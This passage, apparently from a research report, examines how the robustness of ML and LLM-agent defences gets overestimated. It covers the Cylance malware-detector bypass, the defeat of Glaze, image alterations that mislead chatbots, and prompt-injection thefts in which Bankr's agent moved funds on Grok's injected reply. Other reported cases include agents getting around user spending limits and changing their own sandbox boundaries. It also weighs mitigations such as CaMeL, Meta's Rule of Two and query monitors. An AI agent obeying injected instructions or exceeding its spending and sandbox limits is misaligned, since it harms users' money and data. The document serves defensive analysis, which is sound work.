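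Correct answers would not show whether anyone had made a system safer, because someone may understand the problem perfectly but lack the time or authority to act on it. The final questionnaire could therefore ask whether participants had made specific changes, such as removing an agent's permission to send email without approval.

Researchers can follow up with participants after an interview. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that their team was testing language models for writing incident reports, and later sent a message saying the system was in regular use. The researchers could have replied by asking what the engineer remembered about the risks.

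## What happens when robustness is overestimated?

A false belief that a system is robust causes damage only when someone acts on it, for example by letting the system spend money, and an attacker takes advantage. Researchers have documented weak tests and misplaced confidence many times, but there is much less evidence that trust in a defence led someone to take a risk that ended in a loss. Most of the known cases are demonstrations by researchers, and in the clearest theft the safeguard was missing.

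### From a weak test to a loss

The evidence is uneven along the path from belief to harm.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A weak test makes a defence look strong | Strong, from repeated re-tests of published defences |
| People treat the result as security | Some, mostly from small interview studies |
| They give the system more exposure or authority because of it | Very little, since studies rarely record why a company made such a decision |
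| Nobody watches for attacks | Some, since none of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored a model for them |
| An attacker causes harm | A few documented cases, some with disputed causes |

An initial estimate of robustness can be far too high. Against the document-checking system tested by Mohanty and colleagues, a known attack succeeded 1% of the time, but the rate rose to 62% when the attacker adapted to the defence.

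Suppose a company uses a similar system to approve refunds. It expects 100 attacks a year, each costing $1,000 if it succeeds. The company estimates a 1% success rate, so its expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $1,000 a year. It then raises the refund limit, and each successful attack now costs $10,000. The company expects to lose $10,000 a year, but if the true success rate is 62%, it would lose $620,000. If it had known the true rate, it might have kept the old limit or not used the system at all.

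A company can also overestimate robustness by relying on theory. Mohanty and colleagues had calculated that two of their three defense layers would recover the right answer as long as planted documents made up less than half of those the system retrieved. In tests, the limit ranged from 21% to 56%, depending on the document collection. On one collection, the attack succeeded 42% of the time when two of the five retrieved documents were planted, although that share was below the calculated limit.

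Monitoring may not reveal the problem either. An operator might take agreement between the system's three language models as a sign that the system is working properly, but in the tests agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack's success rate approached 99%. Mohanty and colleagues discovered this by attacking their own system, and a company that relied on the ordinary test would have had no reason to look for it.

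### Two misjudged systems

Two people interviewed by Mink and colleagues had mistaken reasons for thinking their models were safe. One was the engineer who believed an adversarial example required access to the company's internal systems, although outsiders could send inputs to its models.

Anyone allowed to use the interface can send an altered input, see the answer and try again. The engineer was picturing an attacker who changes the company's stored data, which would require internal access.

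The other was the banking manager who relied on the security team to stop attacks. The bank's models predicted things like credit scores and property prices from sensitive financial data, and clients could submit inputs and receive the predictions. The manager worried most about data breaches, but described the security team as isolated and had never worked on a project with it.

A client could still learn about the data through the model's answers even if strangers were kept out of the database. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, which can reveal whether a particular person's record was among them. Preventing this requires limiting what the model's answers reveal, for instance through a training method that restricts the influence of any single record.

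Mink and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from interviews, without attacking either system, and they report no loss at either company. False confidence removed a reason to add protection, but the interviews don't show that it led the companies to expose their models, since clients needed access anyway.

Both participants had the wrong attacker in mind, and neither had relied on a flattering test of a defence. This mistake differs from overestimating a particular defence, but it can leave a system just as exposed. Another participant said that nobody at the companies they had worked for cared about the security of machine learning. That is neglect rather than overestimation, since there was no belief in a defence to correct.

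### The Cylance bypass

The security product CylancePROTECT used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. On 18 July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber announced that they could get malicious files past the network by adding text to them, without rewriting the malware. The network had relied too heavily on certain details of a file.

The reported success rates differ. According to the researchers' post, as quoted in the AI Incident Database, the method worked on all ten of the leading malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's public notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports a rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even at 50%, an attacker with five altered files would have a 97% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each file's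 chance is independent of the others.

Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), denied that the bypass was universal and said that it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances. The company added checks for tampering, strengthened the model and removed the details that attackers could most easily manipulate. Customers began receiving the fix automatically on 21 July, three days after the announcement.

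Cylance considered the problem fully fixed, but the CERT Coordination Center did not expect an easy solution. The center thought the details still in use almost certainly gave attackers enough to work with, and it advised customers to add other kinds of protection. It based that judgement partly on attacks in other fields, such as facial recognition, and acknowledged in its notice that there was no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

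This was a demonstration, and neither the notice nor BlackBerry's statement mentions a victim. Customers who treated the neural network as sufficient protection would have overestimated its robustness, but nobody reported how many did. The case shows that the problem could affect a widely sold security product as well as laboratory models.

### Protection tools for artists

Some artists protect their style with tools such as Glaze and Mist, which make slight adversarial changes to a picture before the artist puts it online, so that an image generator trained on it will fail to learn the style. This reverses the usual roles, because the artist is trying to fool a model and the person copying the style is trying to get past the artist's defence.

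Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested three of these tools on the work of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They treated protected pictures with ordinary image-processing methods, most of them older than the tools, and trained a generator on the results. Paid raters then compared the generator's imitations with imitations made from unprotected pictures. Raters would prefer the imitations made from protected pictures about half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

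With the most effective method, the median artist's result was above 40% for every tool. Glaze performed poorly even when nobody tried to defeat it. When the imitations were made with a standard training script that differed slightly from the one in Glaze's original evaluation, raters preferred 30% of those made from protected pictures, while the original results implied a maximum of about 10%.

The raters were not artists, and ten artists are too few to show how protection varies between styles. Most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study that exposed the tools' limits, though a few agreed that the imitations of their own work had succeeded.

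Overestimating protection is especially harmful here because the artist has to act first. Once someone has downloaded a protected picture, the artist can't improve its protection, and the copier can wait for a better way to remove it. After the study, Glaze's developers released version 2.1 to counter the methods used, but the update didn't protect pictures already online. Hönig and colleagues also worry that artists who trust a tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept private, though they did not measure whether anyone had done so.

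*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a second attack, a method of finding and removing the changes made by Glaze and a related tool, NightShade. The University of Cambridge reported that the method recognised NightShade-protected pictures with 99.98% accuracy, and that people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times. Downloads show interest in the tools, but not how many artists relied on them or lost work to imitators as a result.

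### Lending an AI system's authority to a false claim

People increasingly ask AI systems whether a picture is genuine or a product is worth buying, and assume the AI sees the same thing they do. In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit that assumption by altering images so that a model mistook them for something else. The model then answered as it normally would, but about the wrong thing, and its reputation made the false answer more believable.

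In one experiment, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events and asked six models, five times each, whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of its answers, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and a version of Gemini 3 in 100%. In another, they altered a picture of an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Five of the six models said in every attempt that the drug was safe to take during pregnancy.

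A company could easily misjudge this risk by relying on the wrong test. Its model might resist jailbreaks and prompt injection very well and still be fooled by an altered photograph, which contains no instruction to ignore and no request to refuse. Web search may not help the model either, because some altered pictures also misled the image search engines that the researchers tried.

A simple restriction sometimes protected models where image recognition failed. Four models failed to recognise the right public figure in 84% to 96% of altered portraits, and named the person the attacker had chosen in 22% to 54%. The test excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they refuse to identify people in pictures.

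The attacks had limits. The researchers chose suitable images by hand, and pictures with prominent text needed changes up to four times the usual size. Attentive users might notice traces of the changes, or a long answer might reveal the attack by naming the wrong object. Zhang and colleagues report no case of anyone using these attacks to deceive the public. They informed xAI, which runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X, in February 2026, but had received no reply.

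### Agents that lost money

Agents with access to money have already caused losses. Bankr, a service that trades cryptocurrency on written instructions, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* (6 May 2026) reported a theft in which an attacker induced Grok to post a reply that Bankr's agent treated as an order. The agent transferred tokens worth about $200,000 out of Grok's wallet.

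The Insider's Russian-language article *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* reports that Bankr recovered 80% of the money. An earlier version of the agent had refused to act on Grok's replies to prevent prompt injection, but the developers had not carried that block over to the latest version. They added a block again after the theft.

This looks more like neglect than overestimated robustness, because the relevant safeguard was missing. The developers may have assumed it was still there, but the article doesn't report what they believed. Either way, Bankr had let the agent move money without reliably checking who had ordered the transfer.

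On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) reports a loss of at least $170,000, and Bankr promised to compensate users in full. The founder of a security firm blamed the same trust between Grok and Bankr's agent. If he was right, the block introduced after the first theft was not enough, and this would be a rare case of people losing money despite a safeguard that its owner trusted.

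That explanation is uncertain. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that Bankr also raised the possibility of malware on users' devices. One victim saw no sign that anyone had logged into his account, and suspected the attacker had obtained his wallet's private keys some other way.

Researchers have demonstrated other failures of trusted safeguards without hurting anyone. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser agent. The agent required a click before starting certain tasks but did not check that the click came from the user, so another browser extension could fake one and have the agent read the user's email. This was an ordinary software flaw, so making the model resist every prompt injection would not have fixed it. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models got around spending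 limits set by users, according to *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026).

### What broken defences cost research

Researchers also lose time when they build on a defence that doesn't work. In 2021 Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued that altering photographs could not protect people from facial recognition, because whoever collects the pictures can later use a method that defeats the changes. The same argument applies to artists' pictures, yet Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which all appeared in 2023, also relied on altering images. By 2024 other researchers were proposing similar protection for video and audio.

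The developers of most of these tools claimed that they resisted common ways of cleaning up an image. But Mist's developers had tested it against an outdated, low-resolution version of one such method, and a newer version worked much better. Glaze's developers had tested a two-step method, and replacing one of the steps made the method highly effective. Anyone who accepted the original results would have concluded that these methods were not worth pursuing and might not have tried them again.

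Correcting an overestimate of robustness can take a long time. An earlier research group had reported getting past Glaze, but Glaze's developers objected that the group had used automatic measures instead of human judges and that the group's method worked poorly on contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues therefore had to run a new study with human raters. They also could not examine Glaze's code, which its developers had not published and were unable to share, so they tested the finished program instead. They found that contemporary artists were no better protected than historical ones, at 43.5% and 42.2% respectively.

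Building on a broken defence can also create a false appearance of progress. If a defence has a published robust accuracy of 50% but a true robust accuracy of zero, a team that raises the published figure to 55% may have improved nothing. Nobody appears to have estimated how much research effort has gone into such improvements. Other researchers can still learn from a failed defence, as they did from the one by Mohanty and colleagues, but only if someone publishes the failure.

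### Are harmful attacks rare?

Sceptics have long pointed out that few people seem to have been harmed by adversarial examples, despite thousands of papers about them. Zhang and colleagues concede that the attacks have mostly remained "a theoretical curiosity". One reason is that criminals often have easier options. A sticker may be enough to fool a camera, and stealing cryptocurrency may not require an AI agent. The two Bankr thefts came to about $370,000, while Bitcoinist puts the total for two other cryptocurrency thefts in April 2026 at $572 million.

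Even real attacks often seem to fail. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* adds that Zscaler tested one of the attacks on an agent with each of 26 language models, and the agent paid in four cases. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but none of the payments matched the amount the website demanded.

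However, companies may fail to notice successful attacks or choose not to report them. Mink and colleagues list several cases known by 2023. Attackers had fooled Ant Group's facial recognition to impersonate people in financial systems, and others had corrupted malware detection at VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, so that it labelled harmless files as malicious. Mink and colleagues suspect that the true number is higher, because attacks on models are hard to detect and few organisations had begun to check for them. ID.me could count the 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks only because it was looking for them.

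Some attacks are also much easier to notice than others. Anyone can inspect transfers on a public blockchain, which may be why cryptocurrency thefts are so prominent among known agent incidents. A shopper who buys a worse watch because a seller altered its picture will probably never find out. The websites Zscaler found asked for only $1 to $5, and the company suspects the amounts were kept small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. An attacker who took $3 from each of 10,000 people would make $30,000, and perhaps no victim would complain.

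Under-reporting could hide many successful attacks. If, hypothetically, companies noticed one successful attack in 20 and disclosed one in four of those, ten public cases would correspond to 800 attacks. Nobody has measured the real rates, so the true total can't be estimated this way, but the possibility of hidden attacks is a good reason not to treat a short list of incidents as proof of safety.

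The objection is strongest for attacks that exploit subtle changes to images, which have caused little documented harm. It is weaker for agents, which have already lost money and can now do more for an attacker than misclassify an image. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools aimed at agents. It will be hard to establish whether overconfidence is a common cause of the losses until incident reports record what safeguards the owner had, how the owner had tested them and why the system had the permissions that the attacker used.

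## What can practitioners rely on while the problem is open?

Practitioners can rely most on controls that still work after an attacker has fooled the model, such as limits on what its output can trigger. Researchers disagree about how much a robust model adds to these controls. For a classifier that few people attack, the controls may be enough on their own. Agents are a harder case because anyone who can send an agent text can try to attack it, and one successful attack can do much more harm than a wrong label.

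### Does a secure system need a robust model?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies don't need a robust model yet. They compare the expected cost of errors from an ordinary model and a robust one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that attackers have altered, and z the accuracy a company gives up to make the model robust. The comparison assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model makes only its usual share of errors on attacked inputs. If every error costs the same, the two models are equally good when:

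> z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers alter 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95 percentage points. A robust model therefore has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Many robust models lose far more than 0.95 points. The adversarially trained ResNet-50, for example, loses 12.5.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a fraudulent loan can cost far more than an honest mistake, because the attacker may move the money out of reach. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same comparison gives:

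> z = kAp / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 10, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises from 0.95 points to 8.7, and with k = 100 it rises to about 48. A bank and a photo-sharing site could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same formula.

The ordinary model costs less to train. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. Suppose a robust model costs an extra $100,000 to train and loses 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, and every error costs $10. With the original figures for A and p, the robust model saves (0.0095 − 0.005) × $10, or 4.5 cents, per prediction, so the company needs about 2.2 million predictions to recover the extra training cost.

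p is the hardest number to estimate. Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to put the probability of poisoning close to zero for an average company, but practitioners in earlier surveys had reported cases of it. A company can estimate p for its own system by having experts check a random sample of predictions. If they check 1,000 and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attackers altered fewer than about 0.3% of inputs, provided the experts would recognise an attack.

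Raff and colleagues recommend several controls that don't require a robust model. Each leaves some attacks possible.

| Control | How it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A digital signature on each training example and its label | Reveals later changes to either one | Someone may alter the example before it gets a signature, or label it falsely |
| Differential privacy, which adds randomness to limit what a model reveals about any one record | Protects private training data | Accuracy falls, and an attacker may still copy the model |
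| Registration, payment or a security key before anyone can use the model | Makes attacks more expensive and easier to trace | An attacker can register too |
| Regular retraining | May stop an attack prepared on the old model | Attacks often carry over between models |

Raff and colleagues discuss a case in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a facial recognition check at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. The researchers would have required fingerprints, or in-person registration followed by a cryptographic key. Either measure would probably have helped more than a better face recogniser.

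Raff and colleagues consider robustness worth its drawbacks in some cases, such as when a data breach has exposed the model. Another is when a company gives customers software that contains the model, since an attacker can buy a copy and take it apart. This was true of Cylance's malware detector, and they call robust methods one of the few workable remedies in that situation. They also recommend robustness for governments, banks and companies that supply models for other companies' products.

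### How do real attacks compare with research?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence that criminals use the methods researchers study. They found no incident in the AI Incident Database that involved gradients. They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small set of the others the attackers had used simple tricks that were decades old.

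This evidence is incomplete because the researchers saw only pages that the detector was uncertain about. The sample would have excluded any page that an attacker had altered well enough for the detector to label it harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

They also reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get fake websites past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted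 first. A criminal with little time might prefer the third team's method. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

A model may also be hard for attackers to reach. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. The first layers block large-scale automated attacks, and only a few events reach the deep learning models in the last layer. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer gets little feedback. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders usually can't query.

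*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 about how much access outsiders have to their AI systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and send it inputs, as a white-box evasion attack requires, while 34.6% reported enough access for attacks that don't need the model itself.

The survey also compared the number of queries that systems allowed with the number that 11 published black-box evasion attacks needed.

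| Number of queries | Share of participants whose systems allowed this many | Published attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The other 19.1% did not answer. Most of the attacks needed 100 to 1,000 queries. Few systems had a limit in that range, but a system with a higher limit, or none, is also open to those attacks. About 24% of participants allowed at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for ten of the 11 attacks.

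The survey found no significant relationship between participants' knowledge of AI security and how much access they gave outsiders. It relied on self-reports and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about agents.

### Is a partial defence worth having?

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers demand too much of defences. They say reviewers expect a defence to protect an isolated model almost perfectly, even against future attacks, but accept attacks that would rarely work on a real system. Two major security conferences accepted 21 papers on evasion attacks in 2023 and only four on defences. This is weak evidence of unfairness, since good defences may be harder to invent.

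An experiment by Eykholt and colleagues shows what a partial defence can do. Many attacks send a model a long series of nearly identical images. The researchers used a monitor that compares each new image with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if any of them is too similar. They ran a black-box attack on 100 images, and the attacker had to fool the model before the monitor raised an alarm.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 100 |
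|---|---|
| No monitor, with either model | 100 |
| Monitor with an ordinary model | 24 |
| Monitor with an adversarially trained model | 13 |

The monitor prevented most of the attacks, and adversarial training cut the number that still succeeded by almost half. The two measures work better together, which is a reason to use both rather than choose between them.

The perfect success rate without the monitor is surprising, because in a standard test the same kind of attack lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy only from 82.60% to 81.32%. The repeated rounds in the experiment may have allowed larger changes than the stated budget.

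An attacker can also adapt to the monitor by sending harmless images between the attack images. Eykholt and colleagues report that attackers almost always succeeded once they left more than 35 harmless rounds between attack rounds. The attacker has to send extra queries and guess how far back the monitor checks. Someone who prepares an attack on a stand-in model may need to send only one altered image, which gives the monitor no basis for flagging it.

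The monitor raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary images and voice commands. Real users might cause false alarms, for example by submitting the same photograph twice.

Slowing an attacker down is useful if someone detects the attack and responds. Reviewers are right to reject a claim of robustness when an adaptive attack defeats the defence, but if the claim is only that the defence makes attacks slower or easier to notice, that is the claim to test.

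### Why agents need more protection

The evidence on real attackers shows what they did when easier methods were available. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their ordinary security. Attackers may not need gradients to attack a model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could instead make random changes and keep the ones that work best.

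Agents also lack obstacles that protect other systems. A spammer has to get past several layers of Facebook's detector, but an attacker may reach an email agent just by sending a message. Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher and OWASP contributor, warned at a 2026 conference that a successful injection can now set off a chain of real actions instead of just producing a bad answer (Infosecurity Magazine, *Infosecurity Europe*, 2026).

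Both p and k in the formula for comparing models may therefore be much higher for an agent than for an ordinary classifier. The formula would then favour a robust model even if it had serious drawbacks. But no developer has a language model that resists every prompt injection, so they have to limit what an attacker can achieve by fooling the model.

### CaMeL: fixed rules outside the model

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on an idea from the software developer Simon Willison, who proposed using two language models with different permissions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works:

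1. The first model reads the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps and the tools to use. It never reads untrusted text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program.
3. When a step involves untrusted text, a second model extracts the necessary information. This model can't use tools.
4. The interpreter labels every piece of information with its source and the people allowed to read it.
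5. Before each use of a tool, fixed rules check these labels and either allow or refuse the action.

Separating the two models isn't enough without the labels and rules. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in a client's last email. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, but it might make the second model extract the attacker's address. The agent would then follow the program as written and send the report to the attacker. A rule can prevent this by blocking any email that would send the report to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

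If the interpreter works correctly, CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't rewrite the plan and that the agent can't take an action the rules forbid. It doesn't guarantee that the extracted information is true, so a malicious email could still produce a false summary. A badly written rule could also allow a harmful action.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in tests on AgentDojo, with task performance comparable to an unprotected agent's. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The loss is probably larger for tasks that nobody can plan in advance. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever the next email requests, the first model can't write the steps without reading the email.

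Nasr and colleagues excluded designs of this kind from their study, so they did not test CaMeL with the adaptive attacks they used on twelve other defences.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a simpler limit. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities in one session:

- reading material from untrusted sources
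- access to sensitive systems or private data
- changing something or communicating with the outside world.

A person should approve the actions of an agent that needs all three. Developers can follow the rule by removing a permission, without building a new kind of agent. Removing a permission limits what the agent can do, and approvals take a person's time.

The rule is meant only to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection, but a diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's article, labels every pair of abilities "Safe". Fogel considers the rule helpful for limiting damage but not a complete defence, and says researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two of the abilities. In OpenAI's example of the agent that sent a user's resignation to the chief executive, the attacker didn't need any private data.

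Fogel also warns that two other common limits can fail. Lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. Agents' own output has also changed the boundaries of their sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to contain them. A limit is therefore much stronger if the agent cannot change it. Fogel recommends login credentials that soon expire and monitoring that works as fast as the agent.

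A limited search found no figures on how many companies use CaMeL or the Rule of Two. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), mbgsec's commentary on Meta's article, says hard boundaries are becoming popular, but that is one writer's impression.

### An email assistant with one ability missing

Suppose an assistant can read outside messages, open private files and send mail. A stranger emails it an instruction to find the company's salary list and send it back. If the attack works, the stranger gets the list before anyone notices. The next table shows what happens if the developer removes one of the assistant's three abilities.

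| Missing ability | What the assistant can still do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside messages | Answer colleagues' questions using private files | An instruction may arrive from a colleague's hijacked account and cause a leak |
| Opening private files | Answer routine enquiries from customers | The assistant may send fraudulent messages in the user's name |
| Sending mail | Summarise messages and draft replies | A false summary may persuade the user to pay a fake invoice |

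Removing an ability completely is harder than it looks. Blocking messages from strangers doesn't remove all untrusted text, because a colleague may have saved a file from a customer's email. The inbox is also private, so an assistant without access to private data should see only the message it is answering. An assistant that can't send mail may still send information out if it can open web links, or do damage if it can delete messages.

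Splitting the work between two sessions may not help either. If one session summarises outside messages and another, with access to private files, uses the summaries, an instruction in a message could reach the second session through a summary. The developer has to treat the summaries as untrusted too.

For many users, removing an email assistant's ability to send mail is probably the best choice. They still get summaries and drafts, and only have to check each reply and press "send" themselves. This protects them only if they check the recipient and attachments as well as the text. A user who approves 50 messages a day may soon stop checking.

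CaMeL could let the assistant keep all three abilities for some tasks. Suppose the user asks it to answer Anna's latest question using the budget file. The plan takes Anna's address from the user's contacts, so text in a message can't redirect the reply to a stranger. The rules also check that Anna is allowed to read the information from the budget file. A misleading message could still make the assistant send Anna the wrong figure, but she would have permission to see it.

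Without rules like these, an assistant with access to the email account can do anything the account allows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. For example, the assistant might need permission to reply to existing customers, but not to forward attachments or write to new addresses.

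### What to ask about a claim of robustness

Someone who buys or builds a defence will often see a single number, such as "blocks 99% of attacks", but needs several more facts to judge what it means.

| Question | An answer that reveals little | A more useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| What was the threat model? | "Real-world attacks" | What the attacker wanted, knew and could change |
| How many attempts did the attacker have? | An average over single attempts | Success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on the same task |
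| Did the attacker adapt to the defence? | "We used a standard benchmark" | The testers knew how the defence worked and designed attacks for it |
| Who tested it? | The developer alone | Outside testers who could publish a bad result |
| When did they test it, and which version? | No date | A recent date, the exact version and any changes since |

The number of attempts can change the result completely, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5. Adaptive testing can matter even more, as it did for PIGuard.

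A buyer should also ask how many attacks the testers tried. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes. Even then, the result applies only to attacks like the ones they tried.

An outside tester isn't necessarily independent. If the developer chooses the attacks, limits the time or can stop publication, a good result is less convincing. The buyer can ask for the full report, including any tests the defence failed, and ask how much ordinary work the defence blocked.

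The date matters because attackers can study a defence after its release. A new version of the model, an added tool or access to more valuable data can also make an old test irrelevant. If the seller can't answer these questions, the buyer should give the system only the permissions they would give it without the defence.
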